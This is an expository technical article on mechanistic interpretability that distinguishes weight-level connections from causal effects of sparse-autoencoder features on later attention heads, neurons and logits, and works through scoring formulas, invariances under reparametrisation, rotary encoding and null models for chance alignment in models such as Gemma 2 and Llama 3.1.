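# Weight-Level Connections and Causal Effects: Testing How Sparse-Autoencoder Features Act on Later Transformer Components

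## What does it mean for a feature to be wired to a later part of the model?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. In language models, much of this work studies *features*, which are directions in the network's internal activations that often correspond to something a person can name. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, list one in Google's Gemma-2-9B that promotes words such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Researchers find features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, and they usually want to know what a feature does further along in the network. The weights are easy to check. Each later component takes its input through a fixed set of numbers, its weights, so anyone with the model file can compute whether the feature's direction lines up with them. This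 alignment is called a structural, or weight-level, connection, and it may not make any difference when the model runs on actual text.

### A running sum and its readers

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries one vector per token position through its layers. This vector is called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and each layer adds a vector to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

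A component reads the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. A reader is any later component that takes its input from the stream.

Attention heads are readers that move information between positions. Write $x_t$ for the stream at position $t$. The head computes a query, a key and a value there, each a fairly short vector (often 64 or 128 numbers):

$$q_t = x_t W_Q, \qquad k_t = x_t W_K, \qquad v_t = x_t W_V$$

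The head takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at $t$ and at each earlier position, which gives a row of scores. The softmax function turns these scores into positive fractions that sum to one, called the attention pattern at $t$. The head averages the values using these fractions as weights, multiplies the average by an output map $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at $t$. So the query and key maps determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output maps determine what it adds to the stream.

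Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a set of neurons that works on one position at a time. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function (the simplest kind turns negative numbers into zero). The output of this function is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by the activation and adds the result to the stream.

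Before an attention layer, an MLP or the unembedding reads the stream, the model normalises it, which roughly means dividing the vector by its overall size. How strongly a given write affects what these components read therefore depends on everything else in the stream. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their algebra because it merges into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling factor that varies with the stream. Liu and Deng normalise one feature's direction by itself and acknowledge that this is an approximation, since the model only normalises the full sum.

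### Features, and the autoencoder that finds them

The stream has far fewer dimensions than the components that use it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons upstream therefore outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more than *n* things must use directions that overlap. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and it is a likely reason single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

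The residual stream's individual coordinates have no meaning on their own. One could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation preserves how closely a direction written to the stream aligns with a direction read from it, so alignment is the natural quantity to look at.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. For an activation $x$ it computes

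$$z_i = \sigma(u_i \cdot x + c_i) \ \text{ for each feature } i, \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most of the activations $z_i$ at zero, and $c_i$ and $b$ are constants fixed in training. The dictionaries that Liu and Deng studied hold 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9B and 32,768 for Llama-3.1-8B, of which perhaps a few hundred are active at once. Feature $i$ has two vectors. Its encoder vector $u_i$ detects the feature: the larger the dot product with $x$, the larger the activation $z_i$. Its decoder direction $d_i$ is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. These are different vectors, and not always close ones. In the Gemma SAEs their cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) averages about 0.8 and falls to about 0.55 in early layers, and in the Llama SAEs it is well below the Gemma values.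 A connection to a later reader concerns the decoder direction, because that is the vector the reader will meet.

The reconstruction is never perfect. The true stream is

$$x = \hat{x} + e = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

with $e$ for the reconstruction error, the part of the stream that no feature accounts for. Later components read $e$ along with the rest.

Heads and neurons write to the stream. The SAE, which is not part of the model, afterwards picks out the feature $z_i d_i$ as a share of their sum. "The feature writes to the stream" is therefore literally true only in an experiment, when a researcher puts the SAE into the forward pass and changes $z_i$. Setting $z_i$ to zero while leaving the rest unchanged amounts to subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the stream once.

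A transcoder resembles an SAE, but instead of reconstructing its input, it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features stand in for a step of computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a variant whose features read at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Because each feature spans the MLP's nonlinearity, the direct influence of one feature on the next is linear for a given input, provided attention patterns and normalisation are frozen. However, the transcoder can behave differently from the MLPs it replaces. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the replacement reproduced the model's top next token on only half of a set of test prompts, though these were limited to prompts where the model was right but not very confident. Freezing attention also hides any influence a feature has on where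 a head attends, which is how a connection to a head's query map acts.

### No weight changes

People who work on this say things like "the feature writes into the head's query weights". Taken at face value this is wrong, since the query weights stay the same from one input to the next. Split the stream into the feature's share and everything else, $x = r + z_i d_i$. Leaving normalisation aside, the query is

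$$q = xW_Q = rW_Q + z_i\,(d_i W_Q)$$

The matrix $W_Q$ is fixed, so the feature's activation changes only the vector that $W_Q$ multiplies. The term $d_i W_Q$ is the query that the feature would produce alone, and one can compute it from the weights without running the model. If $W_Q$ maps $d_i$ to zero, the feature cannot directly change this head's query, however active it is.

The same is true of the key map, except that the key affects attention from different positions. A feature active at position *p* shifts the query at *p*, which changes how much *p* attends to itself and to earlier tokens. It also shifts the key at *p*, which changes how much later positions attend to *p*.

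All of this describes a direct path, on which the feature's vector stays in the stream until the reader multiplies it. Elhage and colleagues observed that multiplying a component's output weights by any later component's input weights gives a virtual weight between them, no matter how many layers lie in between. On a mediated path, a head or neuron in one of those layers reads the feature's vector and writes something else, and the final reader responds to that. Ameisen and colleagues divide the paths between transcoder features more finely, and still count a route through the value and output maps of attention heads as "attention-direct". For a feature and a reader, it is simpler to call any route through an intervening component mediated.

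How much this matters depends on the distance between the feature and its reader. If the SAE sits at the end of layer *L* and the reader is a head in layer *L*+1, only normalisation lies between them, so the direct path is the only path. Liu and Deng study only this case, and acknowledge that their scores would miss features whose main readers are in later layers. If the reader is ten layers later, the direct path is one of a great many. Removing the feature at its source affects all of these paths at once, while the alignment between $d_i$ and the reader's weights describes only the direct path.

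### Three different claims

Somebody who says that a feature "connects to" a reader could mean any of the following.

- **Structural:** the reader's weights respond to the feature's decoder direction. This is a fact about two sets of numbers in a file.
- **Local effect:** on real inputs where the feature is active, removing it changes the reader, for instance a head's attention pattern or a neuron's activation.
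- **Behavioural effect:** removing it changes what the model outputs, or how well it does a task.

A three-dimensional example is enough to show the difference between a weight-level connection and a causal effect. The feature's decoder direction is (1, 0, 0) and its activation is 2, so it adds (2, 0, 0) to the residual stream. A later neuron has input weights (3, 0, −4), and its activation is zero whenever the dot product of those weights with the stream is negative. The model's output is represented by one logit, which equals the stream's second coordinate.

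The structural connection is plainly there. The dot product of decoder direction and input weights is 3, and the cosine similarity is 0.6. But suppose that in real text, whenever this feature is active, some earlier head has also written a 3 on the third axis, so that the stream is (2, 1, 3). The neuron computes 3·2 − 4·3 = −6 and stays at zero. Without the feature the stream is (0, 1, 3), the neuron computes −12, and it stays at zero again. The logit is 1 both times. Changing the context, and then the neuron's output weights, brings the missing effects back one at a time:

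| Stream before the neuron | Neuron's output weights | Activation, with feature → without | Logit, with feature → without | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | structural only |
| (2, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 → 0 | 1 → 1 | structural, local |
| (2, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 → 0 | 3 → 1 | structural, local, behavioural |

The structural score is the same in every row because its calculation doesn't take into account the rest of the stream or what the neuron does with its activation.

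The top row also shows that the result depends on what is measured. The neuron's activation did not change, but the input to its nonlinearity changed by six, and a researcher who recorded that input would report a local effect. The problem is worse for attention heads. The query map is linear, so if $d_i W_Q$ is not zero, removing an active feature will change the query almost by definition (normalisation only makes this less exact). A changed query is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond the alignment between the feature and the query weights. Whether the attention pattern changes has to be tested, because it depends on which keys are present and on the softmax.

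The toy model omits normalisation. With normalisation, the neuron in the top row would still be inactive, because dividing a negative number by a positive one leaves it negative. But the logit would rise slightly, because removing the feature shrinks the stream's size, and the model divides what remains by that size. Removing a feature of equal length that points in another irrelevant direction would cause the same small rise. So a tiny change in the output after a feature is removed doesn't prove that the feature was wired to that output.

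Liu and Deng tested local and output effects separately, on features they had selected in different ways. Where a feature aligned with a head's query map, they removed it and measured the change in that head's attention pattern. Where a feature aligned with the unembedding of particular tokens, they removed it and measured the change in a token's logit. Both tests are causal, but the first does not show that the change in attention alters a prediction. A large virtual weight may even be irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls such a weight an interference weight.

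### What neuroscientists mean by "functional"

Brain researchers have separate terms for wiring and influence, though they use one of the words above differently. According to *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity*, network neuroscience distinguishes structural, functional and effective connectivity. Structural connectivity is anatomical, such as the white-matter tracts between regions. The review *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* defines functional connectivity as statistical dependence between the activity of two systems, whatever its cause. Effective connectivity is one system's influence on another. *Functional connectivity in in vitro neuronal assemblies* likewise distinguishes neurons whose spikes correlate from a neuron that directly alters another's firing.

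For SAE features, "functional" here means causal. A functional connection is an effect of the feature through a reader, demonstrated by intervening on real inputs. The brain literature calls its counterpart *effective* connectivity. *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* states that anatomical connectivity "constrains but does not determine effective connectivity". The same relation holds well for SAE features, and the top row of the table is a small example. In practice, though, anyone who has a transformer's weights has its full wiring, whereas until recently the nematode *C. elegans* was the only adult animal with a completely known wiring diagram.

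Machine learning papers use these neuroscience terms in different ways. *Artificial Structure Function Search* (Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues, 2026) builds its "artificial functional connectivity" from the cosine similarity between units' activations across many samples, which follows the neuroscientists' statistical sense. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups SAE features into "parcels" and measures how the parcels' activity is coupled during a task. It interprets that coupling within a map of structural connections, because coupling alone does not establish directed influence.

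Co-activation can be misleading evidence of a causal effect. A feature for French text and a neuron that responds to accented letters will be active on many of the same tokens even if neither affects the other, because both respond to the same text. Conversely, a feature that reliably silences a neuron has a strong causal effect on it, but the two will rarely be active together.

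## How is a connection scored from the weights alone?

A weight score can be computed without running any text, whereas co-activation depends on the text chosen. The score is the feature's decoder direction multiplied by a reader's weights, usually divided by the size of each. For a neuron, this takes one line of arithmetic. Attention heads need more care, because a plausible calculation can give a number that depends only on how the model's weights happen to be stored and is unrelated to its behaviour.

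### Neurons

Let $w$ be a neuron's input weights. Leaving normalisation aside, a feature with activation $z_i$ adds $z_i\,(d_i \cdot w)$ to the neuron's input. The usual score is the cosine

$$\cos(d_i, w) = \frac{d_i \cdot w}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. SAE activations are normally zero or positive, so the sign has a plain meaning: a feature with a positive cosine raises the neuron's input, and one with a negative cosine lowers it. A cosine of −0.5 is as strong a connection as 0.5, since a feature that keeps a neuron silent may matter as much as one that switches it on. A list sorted from highest to lowest puts these features at the bottom, where nobody looks.

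Many recent models, Llama among them, use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. One set, $w_g$, feeds a gate and the other, $w_u$, feeds what engineers call the up-projection. The neuron's activation is the product

$$h = \varphi(w_g \cdot x)\,(w_u \cdot x)$$

with $\varphi$ a nonlinear function. A feature therefore has two cosines with the neuron, and neither is enough to predict which way $h$ moves. Suppose that $\varphi$ just turns negative numbers into zero, and that the rest of the stream gives 2 at the gate and −1 at the up-projection, so $h$ is −2. A feature that adds 1 at the gate takes $h$ to −3. If the up-projection had read +1, the same feature would have taken $h$ from 2 to 3. A feature aligned only with $w_u$ has no effect at all while the gate is at zero.

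The sign of the second cosine is also partly arbitrary. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a neuron's up-projection weights by a constant and dividing its output weights by the same constant, with the gate held fixed, leaves the block's function unchanged. This also holds for a constant of −1, so a negative cosine with $w_u$ means little without looking at the neuron's output weights. The sign of the gate cosine is not arbitrary in this way, because $\varphi$ treats positive and negative inputs differently.

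### Queries, keys and pairs of features

For a head, the starting point is $q_i = d_i W_Q$, the query that the feature would produce alone. It doesn't show what the head would attend to, since that depends on the keys. Liu and Deng therefore score pairs of features. With $k_j = d_j W_K$ for the key side,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the head's width, the number of entries in its query. The square root is there because the model divides by it too before applying the softmax.

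The formula comes from writing out the stream at both positions as a sum of features and multiplying the two sums. If $z_i$ are the activations at the position that attends and $z'_j$ those at the position it attends to, the head's score for that pair of positions is

$$\sum_i \sum_j z_i\, z'_j\, s_{ij} + \text{other terms}$$

The other terms involve the decoder's constant vector $b$ and the reconstruction error, which Liu and Deng leave out of their derivation. Each $s_{ij}$ is the amount by which the head's score rises when both features are active at strength one. An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, expands attention scores into pairs of features in the same way.

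A feature changes the attention pattern only if its score $s_{ij}$ differs between keys, because adding the same number to every key's score leaves the softmax output unchanged. For example, a feature whose $s_{ij}$ is 0.3 with every key has no effect on the pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng found that the scores, averaged over keys and summed, were negative at almost every depth, but they rightly did not conclude that the features repel attention.

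To allow for this, they added a second step that simulates competition between features. They applied the softmax to each row of pair scores, as though feature *i* had to divide its attention among every feature in the dictionary. A feature counts as a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, its ten largest shares add up to more than 0.95. It counts as a "key hub" if the ten largest shares it receives in some head average more than 0.25. The competition is artificial, as they acknowledge, because it includes the whole dictionary, most of which is inactive in any real forward pass. Whether a feature counts as a specialist therefore depends on the dictionary and the cutoff. On average, about 54% of features per layer qualify as query specialists in Gemma-2-9B and about 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and Deng suggest that Llama's larger dictionary accounts for some of the gap.

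### Why single columns of a query matrix mislead

Each column of $W_Q$ produces one entry of the query, by a dot product with the stream. It is tempting to treat the columns as neurons and look for one that has a high cosine with the feature. But a head never uses an entry of the query by itself. It only uses the dot product of query and key, and many different pairs of matrices give the same dot products. Take any invertible matrix $A$ of the head's width, replace $W_Q$ by $W_Q A$, and replace $W_K$ by $W_K A^{-\top}$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. Then

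$$(W_Q A)(W_K A^{-\top})^\top = W_Q A A^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

and every attention score stays the same. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that this is exact, including for heads with bias terms, provided the biases change along with the weights.

A small example shows how misleading the cosines can be. Let the first column of $W_Q$ be (1, 0, 0), the second (0, 1, 0), and the feature's direction (1, 0, 0). The cosines are 1 and 0, suggesting that the feature drives the first query entry. If $A$ changes the columns to (0.1, 1, 0) and (−0.1, 1, 0), the cosines drop to about 0.10 and −0.10, and the feature appears almost unrelated to this head. The query changes from (1, 0) to (0.1, −0.1), but a key that was (3, 2) becomes (16, −14), so the dot product is 3 in both cases.

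Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate a theorem that makes this precise for attention without rotary position encoding. For almost all weights, two attention layers compute the same function only if they differ by such a change, by the corresponding change to the value and output maps, or by a reordering of the heads. On the query–key side, a head's function therefore determines the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ but not $W_Q$ or $W_K$ separately. Any score that uses $W_Q$ alone should be checked to see whether it depends on the choice of $A$.

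### One coefficient for every kind of reader

Elhage and colleagues met the same problem when they wanted to know whether one head reads what another has written. Their composition scores multiply the later head's combined reading matrix by the earlier head's combined writing matrix, and compare the size of the result with the sizes of the two. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends the formula to writers and readers of any shape and names it the coupling coefficient:

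$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Wang writes stream vectors as columns, so $W$ contains what the writer adds to the stream, and $R$ multiplies it from the left. The Frobenius norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms, as *formalizing composition* notes in discussing Elhage and colleagues' measure, so $C$ lies between 0 and 1.

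For one feature and one neuron, $W$ is the single column $d_i$ and $R$ is the single row $w$. Their product is one number, $w \cdot d_i$, whose Frobenius norm is its absolute value. Hence

$$C = \frac{|w \cdot d_i|}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert} = |\cos(d_i, w)|$$

The same holds for any pair of rank-one matrices, which each respond to one direction and write along one direction. The coefficient loses the sign, so the plain cosine is worth keeping for neurons.

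For a head's query side, the reader is the whole product:

$$C_Q = \frac{\lVert d_i W_Q W_K^\top\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert W_Q W_K^\top\rVert_F}$$

Wang's reason for using the product is stated for keys but also applies to queries. A part of the query that no key can match contributes nothing to any attention score, and $C_Q$ gives it no weight. Wang computed $C$ for the heads, neurons and embedding matrices of seven models. Wang notes that SAE features could serve as writers and readers in the same way, but leaves that to future work.

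The coefficient also takes into account how strongly a head responds to each direction. Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, each with its own gain (the singular value). Let $p_k$ be the fraction of the total squared gain that belongs to direction *k*, and $\theta_k$ the angle between that direction and $d_i$. Wang's general identity reduces, for a single feature, to

$$C^2 = \sum_k p_k \cos^2\theta_k$$

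A simpler score is the share of $d_i$'s length that lies in the query subspace, the set of stream directions from which the head can build a query. This share is $\lVert P d_i\rVert / \lVert d_i\rVert$, where $P$ projects onto that subspace. It shows whether the head could read a direction, but it ignores the gains, so $C_Q$ gives a better idea of how strongly the head would respond. Wang objects to a head-to-head measure by Yamagiwa and colleagues because it discards gains in the same way. Suppose a head turns the stream $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$ into the query $(10x_1, x_2)$, and its key map scales both query components equally. The direction (0, 1, 0) lies entirely in the query subspace and scores 1 on the simpler measure, but its $C_Q$ is only about 0.10. The direction (0.5, 0, 0.87) has half its length in the subspace, but its $C_Q$ is about 0.50, so the head responds to it five times as strongly.

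| Score for a feature and a head | Same for every choice of $A$? | Includes the head's gains? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with one column of $W_Q$ | No | No |
| $\lVert d_i W_Q\rVert / (\lVert d_i\rVert \lVert W_Q\rVert_F)$ | Only if $A$ is a rotation or a uniform rescaling | Query side only |
| Share of $d_i$ in the query subspace | Yes | No |
| $C_Q$, from the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ | Yes | Yes |
| Pair score $s_{ij}$ | Yes | Yes, for one pair |

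Wang does use the second-row score when pooling all of a model's heads to find important stream directions, so the result depends partly on how training happened to divide the computation between queries and keys.

$C_Q$ can be low even for a feature that lies wholly inside a head's query subspace. If a head of width 64 responds equally to 64 directions, each $p_k$ is 1/64 and such a feature has a $C_Q$ of 0.125, the highest score possible with that head. For a neuron, 0.125 would be a loose alignment, seven degrees off perpendicular. The average of $C^2$ under random orientation is the same for neurons and heads, which supports Wang's description of $C$ as putting them on a common scale, but their maximum values are very different. Raw values of $C$ are therefore good for ranking features against one reader but poor for ranking readers against each other.

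### Rotary position encoding

Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 both use rotary position encoding to represent token order in their attention heads. This method splits the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position *m* and a key at position *n*, the matrix between the two streams becomes $W_Q R_{m-n} W_K^\top$, where $R_{m-n}$ now denotes a rotation rather than a reader and depends on how far apart the tokens are.

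This greatly restricts $A$, because $R_{m-n}$ is now between $A$ and its inverse, so they cancel only if $A$ commutes with every such rotation. Tran and colleagues prove that this leaves one rotation and one rescaling per plane. For a head of width 128, the number of adjustable values falls from 16,384 to 128. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for rotations that make models easier to compress, finds the same planar rotations but does not use them because there are too few to help.

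For the purpose of scoring features, what remains is still enough to cause trouble. One can rotate the two columns of a plane into each other at will, so neither column's cosine is safe. One can also multiply all of a head's query weights by ten and divide its key weights by ten. *Same Function, Different Gradients* confirms that this uniform rescaling is compatible with rotary encoding, which means that the length of $q_i$ is not comparable from one head to another. (Where several query heads share one key map, they have to be rescaled together.)

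Rotary encoding also makes the connection itself depend on distance. The pair score for tokens *m* − *n* apart is

$$s_{ij}(m-n) = \frac{q_i R_{m-n} k_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Liu and Deng's formula omits the rotary rotation, so it gives the score for a token attending to itself. In the original rotary scheme, the fastest plane turns by one radian per token. If a feature pair's whole score comes from that plane, and its query and key point the same way at distance zero, then at a distance of three tokens the score has the opposite sign and nearly the same magnitude (the cosine of three radians is −0.99). A score from the slowest planes would barely change over hundreds of tokens. $C_Q$ has the same limitation, and including the rotation and computing the score at several distances would fix both.

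Tables of the largest query–key products exist for the heads in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, computed from an SAE with about 16,000 features and ignoring rotary encoding. In head 7, a feature labelled "conditional phrases or questions" scores 0.328 with itself, and one about performance metrics scores 0.322 with itself. The two scores between them are −0.327 and −0.324. The product of the two positive scores nearly equals the product of the two negative ones (both are about 0.106), as would happen if the head were reading a single axis with the two features at opposite ends. The four scores may well reflect a single fact, and that fact could be more about a pair of nearly opposite decoder directions than about a circuit in which questions attend to questions and avoid metrics.

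Head 0 of the same layer seems to attend mostly to the previous token. Its largest scores are only about 0.10 in magnitude, less than a third of head 7's. Low pair scores are unsurprising for a head that attends mainly by position, and they don't mean the head is inactive.

### Gains, centring and sizes

Part of the normalisation before each read is the same for every input, so one can move it into the weights. The model multiplies each coordinate of the stream by a learned gain. Multiplying the reader's weight for that coordinate by the gain instead has the same effect, and researchers call this folding. Folding can change a score substantially. In the earlier toy example, a neuron with input weights (3, 0, −4) had a cosine of 0.6 with the direction (1, 0, 0). If the third coordinate has a gain of a quarter, the effective input weights are (3, 0, −1) and the cosine is 0.95.

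GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates, so no reader receives the part of a decoder direction that is equal in all coordinates. For these models, we therefore centre both the folded weights and the decoder direction by subtracting the mean of each, which turns (2, 0, 1) into (1, −1, 0). Wang centres the writers for this reason, so that their sizes measure only what a reader could receive. Llama and Gemma use a variant without the subtraction, so only the gains need folding.

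Folding can't remove the division by the stream's overall size. At any one position, this division scales everything a reader receives by the same number, so it doesn't affect which features contribute most to that reader, but it does make the same connection stronger at some positions than at others. Liu and Deng compared attention scores with and without their feature-by-feature normalisation in 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B. The rank correlations averaged between about 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the layer. This suggests that the ordering doesn't depend much on their normalisation, although neither version includes the division the model performs on real text.

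After folding, the feature's actual contribution to a neuron's input is

$$\frac{z_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert \tilde w\rVert \cos(d_i, \tilde w)}{\text{size of the stream}}$$

with $\tilde w$ the folded weights. The cosine is one factor of several. Take a neuron whose folded weights have length 5, two decoder directions of length 1, and a stream whose size is 1. A feature with cosine 0.6 and activation 2 contributes 6. A feature with cosine 0.2 and activation 30 contributes 30. Sorting by cosine puts them in the wrong order, and so would sorting by any other weight score, because the activations aren't in the weights.

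It still makes sense to divide by the decoder's length, because the length has no meaning apart from the typical activation. In a typical SAE, one can double $d_i$ and halve $z_i$ by adjusting the encoder, and the reconstruction stays the same. An unnormalised dot product therefore mixes a real quantity with an arbitrary one. Liu and Deng describe a related problem that arises when a large dictionary splits one direction $x$ into two features, $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$. Each has only a fraction of the original's pair score with any key, so both may fall below a cutoff that the original would have passed. Cosines avoid this problem because the two features are parallel, but they would not avoid it if the features pointed in different directions.

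### Comparing features with features

With SAEs at two layers, one can compare a feature from the earlier SAE directly with a feature from the later one. There are two ways to do this, which papers sometimes treat as nearly equivalent.

The first score is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder vector, $d_i \cdot u_j$. It measures how much the earlier feature would raise the input to the later feature's detector if it stayed in the stream unchanged, so a high score indicates that the earlier feature may be read. The second score is the cosine between the two decoder directions, $d_i$ and $d_j$. A high cosine shows that the same direction recurs at both layers, which can happen without any head or neuron having read it, because the stream carries vectors forward.

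The decoder-to-decoder score and the decoder-to-encoder cosine can differ widely. If $d_i$ and $d_j$ are identical, but the later feature's encoder has a cosine of only 0.55 with its decoder (about the average in early layers of the Gemma SAEs), the decoder-to-decoder score is 1 and the decoder-to-encoder cosine is 0.55. The decoder-to-encoder cosine can also be the higher of the two. If $d_j$ is (1, 0), $u_j$ is (0.8, 0.6) and $d_i$ is (0, 1), the decoders are perpendicular, but the decoder-to-encoder cosine is 0.6, so the earlier feature would help to activate the later one.

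Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, match decoder directions to trace where features in Gemma 2 2B come from. For each feature in the stream after a layer, they find the most similar decoder direction in the stream before the layer, in the output of the layer's MLP, and in the output of its attention. A close match only in the earlier stream suggests that the feature was already there, while a close match in the MLP output but not in the earlier stream suggests that the MLP produced it. They chain these matches from layer to layer because meanings shift too much across many layers for a direct comparison. When they removed matched predecessors from the model's activations, removing the closest match turned off the later feature more often than removing one picked at random from the five closest. Decoder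 matching is therefore informative about a feature's origins, but it is less suited to finding the later components that read the feature, and it requires both dictionaries to describe the same space. Google's published attention SAEs for this model work on vectors of 2,048 numbers and its stream SAEs on vectors of 2,304, so Laptev and colleagues had to train their own.

Laptev and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one by Dunefsky and colleagues, who multiplied decoders by encoders to link transcoder features through MLP layers. A transcoder's encoder sits at the input of an MLP, so a large product there may indicate a step of computation. With ordinary SAEs on the residual stream, a large product may only mean that a direction has persisted across layers.

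To score a route through a head, one inserts the head's value and output maps between the two vectors, $d_i W_V W_O \cdot u_j$. The layer 13 tables for Gemma 2 2B include these products, and some are easier to interpret than others. In head 0, a feature for references to scientific research promotes one for past participles and auxiliary verbs of completed action (0.29), which is plausible given how scientists write. The largest product in the same list, 0.63, connects a feature for the word "little" to one for mathematical equations and has no obvious interpretation. The automatic labels may be poor, and the calculation skips the layer's MLP, which comes before the later SAE. Some of the large values may also arise by chance, because thousands of directions are packed into 2,304 dimensions. Judging this requires a comparison with the scores of unrelated vectors.

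NeuroCogMap, by Sun and colleagues, works at a much coarser scale. It groups SAE features into parcels, 270 of them in Gemma 2 2B, and joins the parcels by directed links between layers to form what it calls a "structural connectome". The parcels are based on how features respond to tasks, so the map's nodes depend on data, although the name suggests a map built from weights alone. If the links record directions that recur across layers, two parcels may be joined because they hold the same content at successive depths. A link would make one parcel a candidate cause of activity in another only if it were based on what later weights can read.

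## How much alignment would random vectors show?

In a space of thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors usually have cosines much smaller than 0.10, so a cosine of 0.10 between a feature and a neuron may be meaningful even though the two vectors are 84 degrees apart. Judging a score requires a null model, a rule for generating comparison scores in which the connection of interest is absent. The simplest null model replaces the feature's decoder direction with a direction drawn uniformly at random and leaves the reader's weights unchanged. For neurons, the distribution of these scores has an exact formula.

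Gemma 2 2B is a convenient example. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), its residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and each layer has eight query heads of width 256. That report gives the MLP's width as 18,432, while Hugging Face's *gemma-2-2b / config.json*, a copy of the model's configuration file, gives 9,216. The larger figure probably counts gate and up-projection weights separately, which would mean each layer has 9,216 neurons with two input vectors each. The example dictionary has 16,384 features, the size that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes as standard for this model.

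### One random direction and one neuron

Let the neuron's input weights have any direction at all, and rotate the space so that they lie along the first axis. The cosine with a random unit vector $v$ is then just $v$'s first coordinate. Its mean is zero, because $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to one and no coordinate is special, so each square has mean $1/d$:

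$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

For the whole distribution, build $v$ by drawing $d$ independent standard normal numbers $g_1, \dots, g_d$ and dividing by the length of the resulting vector. The squared cosine is the share of the total that comes from the first number:

$$\cos^2 = \frac{g_1^2}{g_1^2 + \dots + g_d^2} \sim \text{Beta}\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{d-1}{2}\right)$$

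The Beta distribution is the standard one for shares of this kind. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the equivalent density for the cosine $c$ itself, which is proportional to $(1-c^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. The toy neuron with a cosine of 0.6 was therefore unremarkable, as 40% of random directions would do as well or better in size. In 2,304 dimensions the exponent is about 1,150, and the density is very close to a normal curve with standard deviation

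$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{48} \approx 0.021$$

About two thirds of random directions have a cosine with the neuron between about -0.02 and 0.02, which puts them within 1.2 degrees of perpendicular to it.

Dividing a cosine by its chance standard deviation gives a z-score. For Gemma 2 2B this means multiplying by 48, so a cosine of 0.10 has a z-score of 4.8. A random direction has a cosine of at least 0.10 in absolute value about once in 660,000 draws. This probability is the p-value, which is how often the null model would produce a score at least as extreme as the real one. It is correct for a neuron chosen in advance.

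### Two chance levels for the same head

Suppose somebody reports that a third of a feature's length lies in a head's query subspace. This sounds like a strong connection, but it is what a random vector would show. Each of the 2,304 dimensions takes an equal share of a random vector's squared length on average, and the query subspace has 256 of them, so the typical share of the length is

$$\sqrt{\frac{256}{2304}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

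with a standard deviation of only about 0.014. The same calculation for Gemma 2 27B, whose stream has 4,608 dimensions and whose heads have width 128, gives one sixth. A raw share of 0.3 is thus slightly below chance in the small model and far above it in the large one. The subspaces are also less exclusive than they may seem. If they don't overlap, the eight query subspaces in one layer of the 2B model cover 2,048 of the 2,304 dimensions, and a random vector has about 94% of its length in their combined span.

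The coupling coefficient $C_Q$, which takes the head's gains into account, has a mean square of $1/d$ whatever those gains are. Its chance level for this head is therefore about 0.021, the same as for a neuron, compared with 0.33 for the other score.
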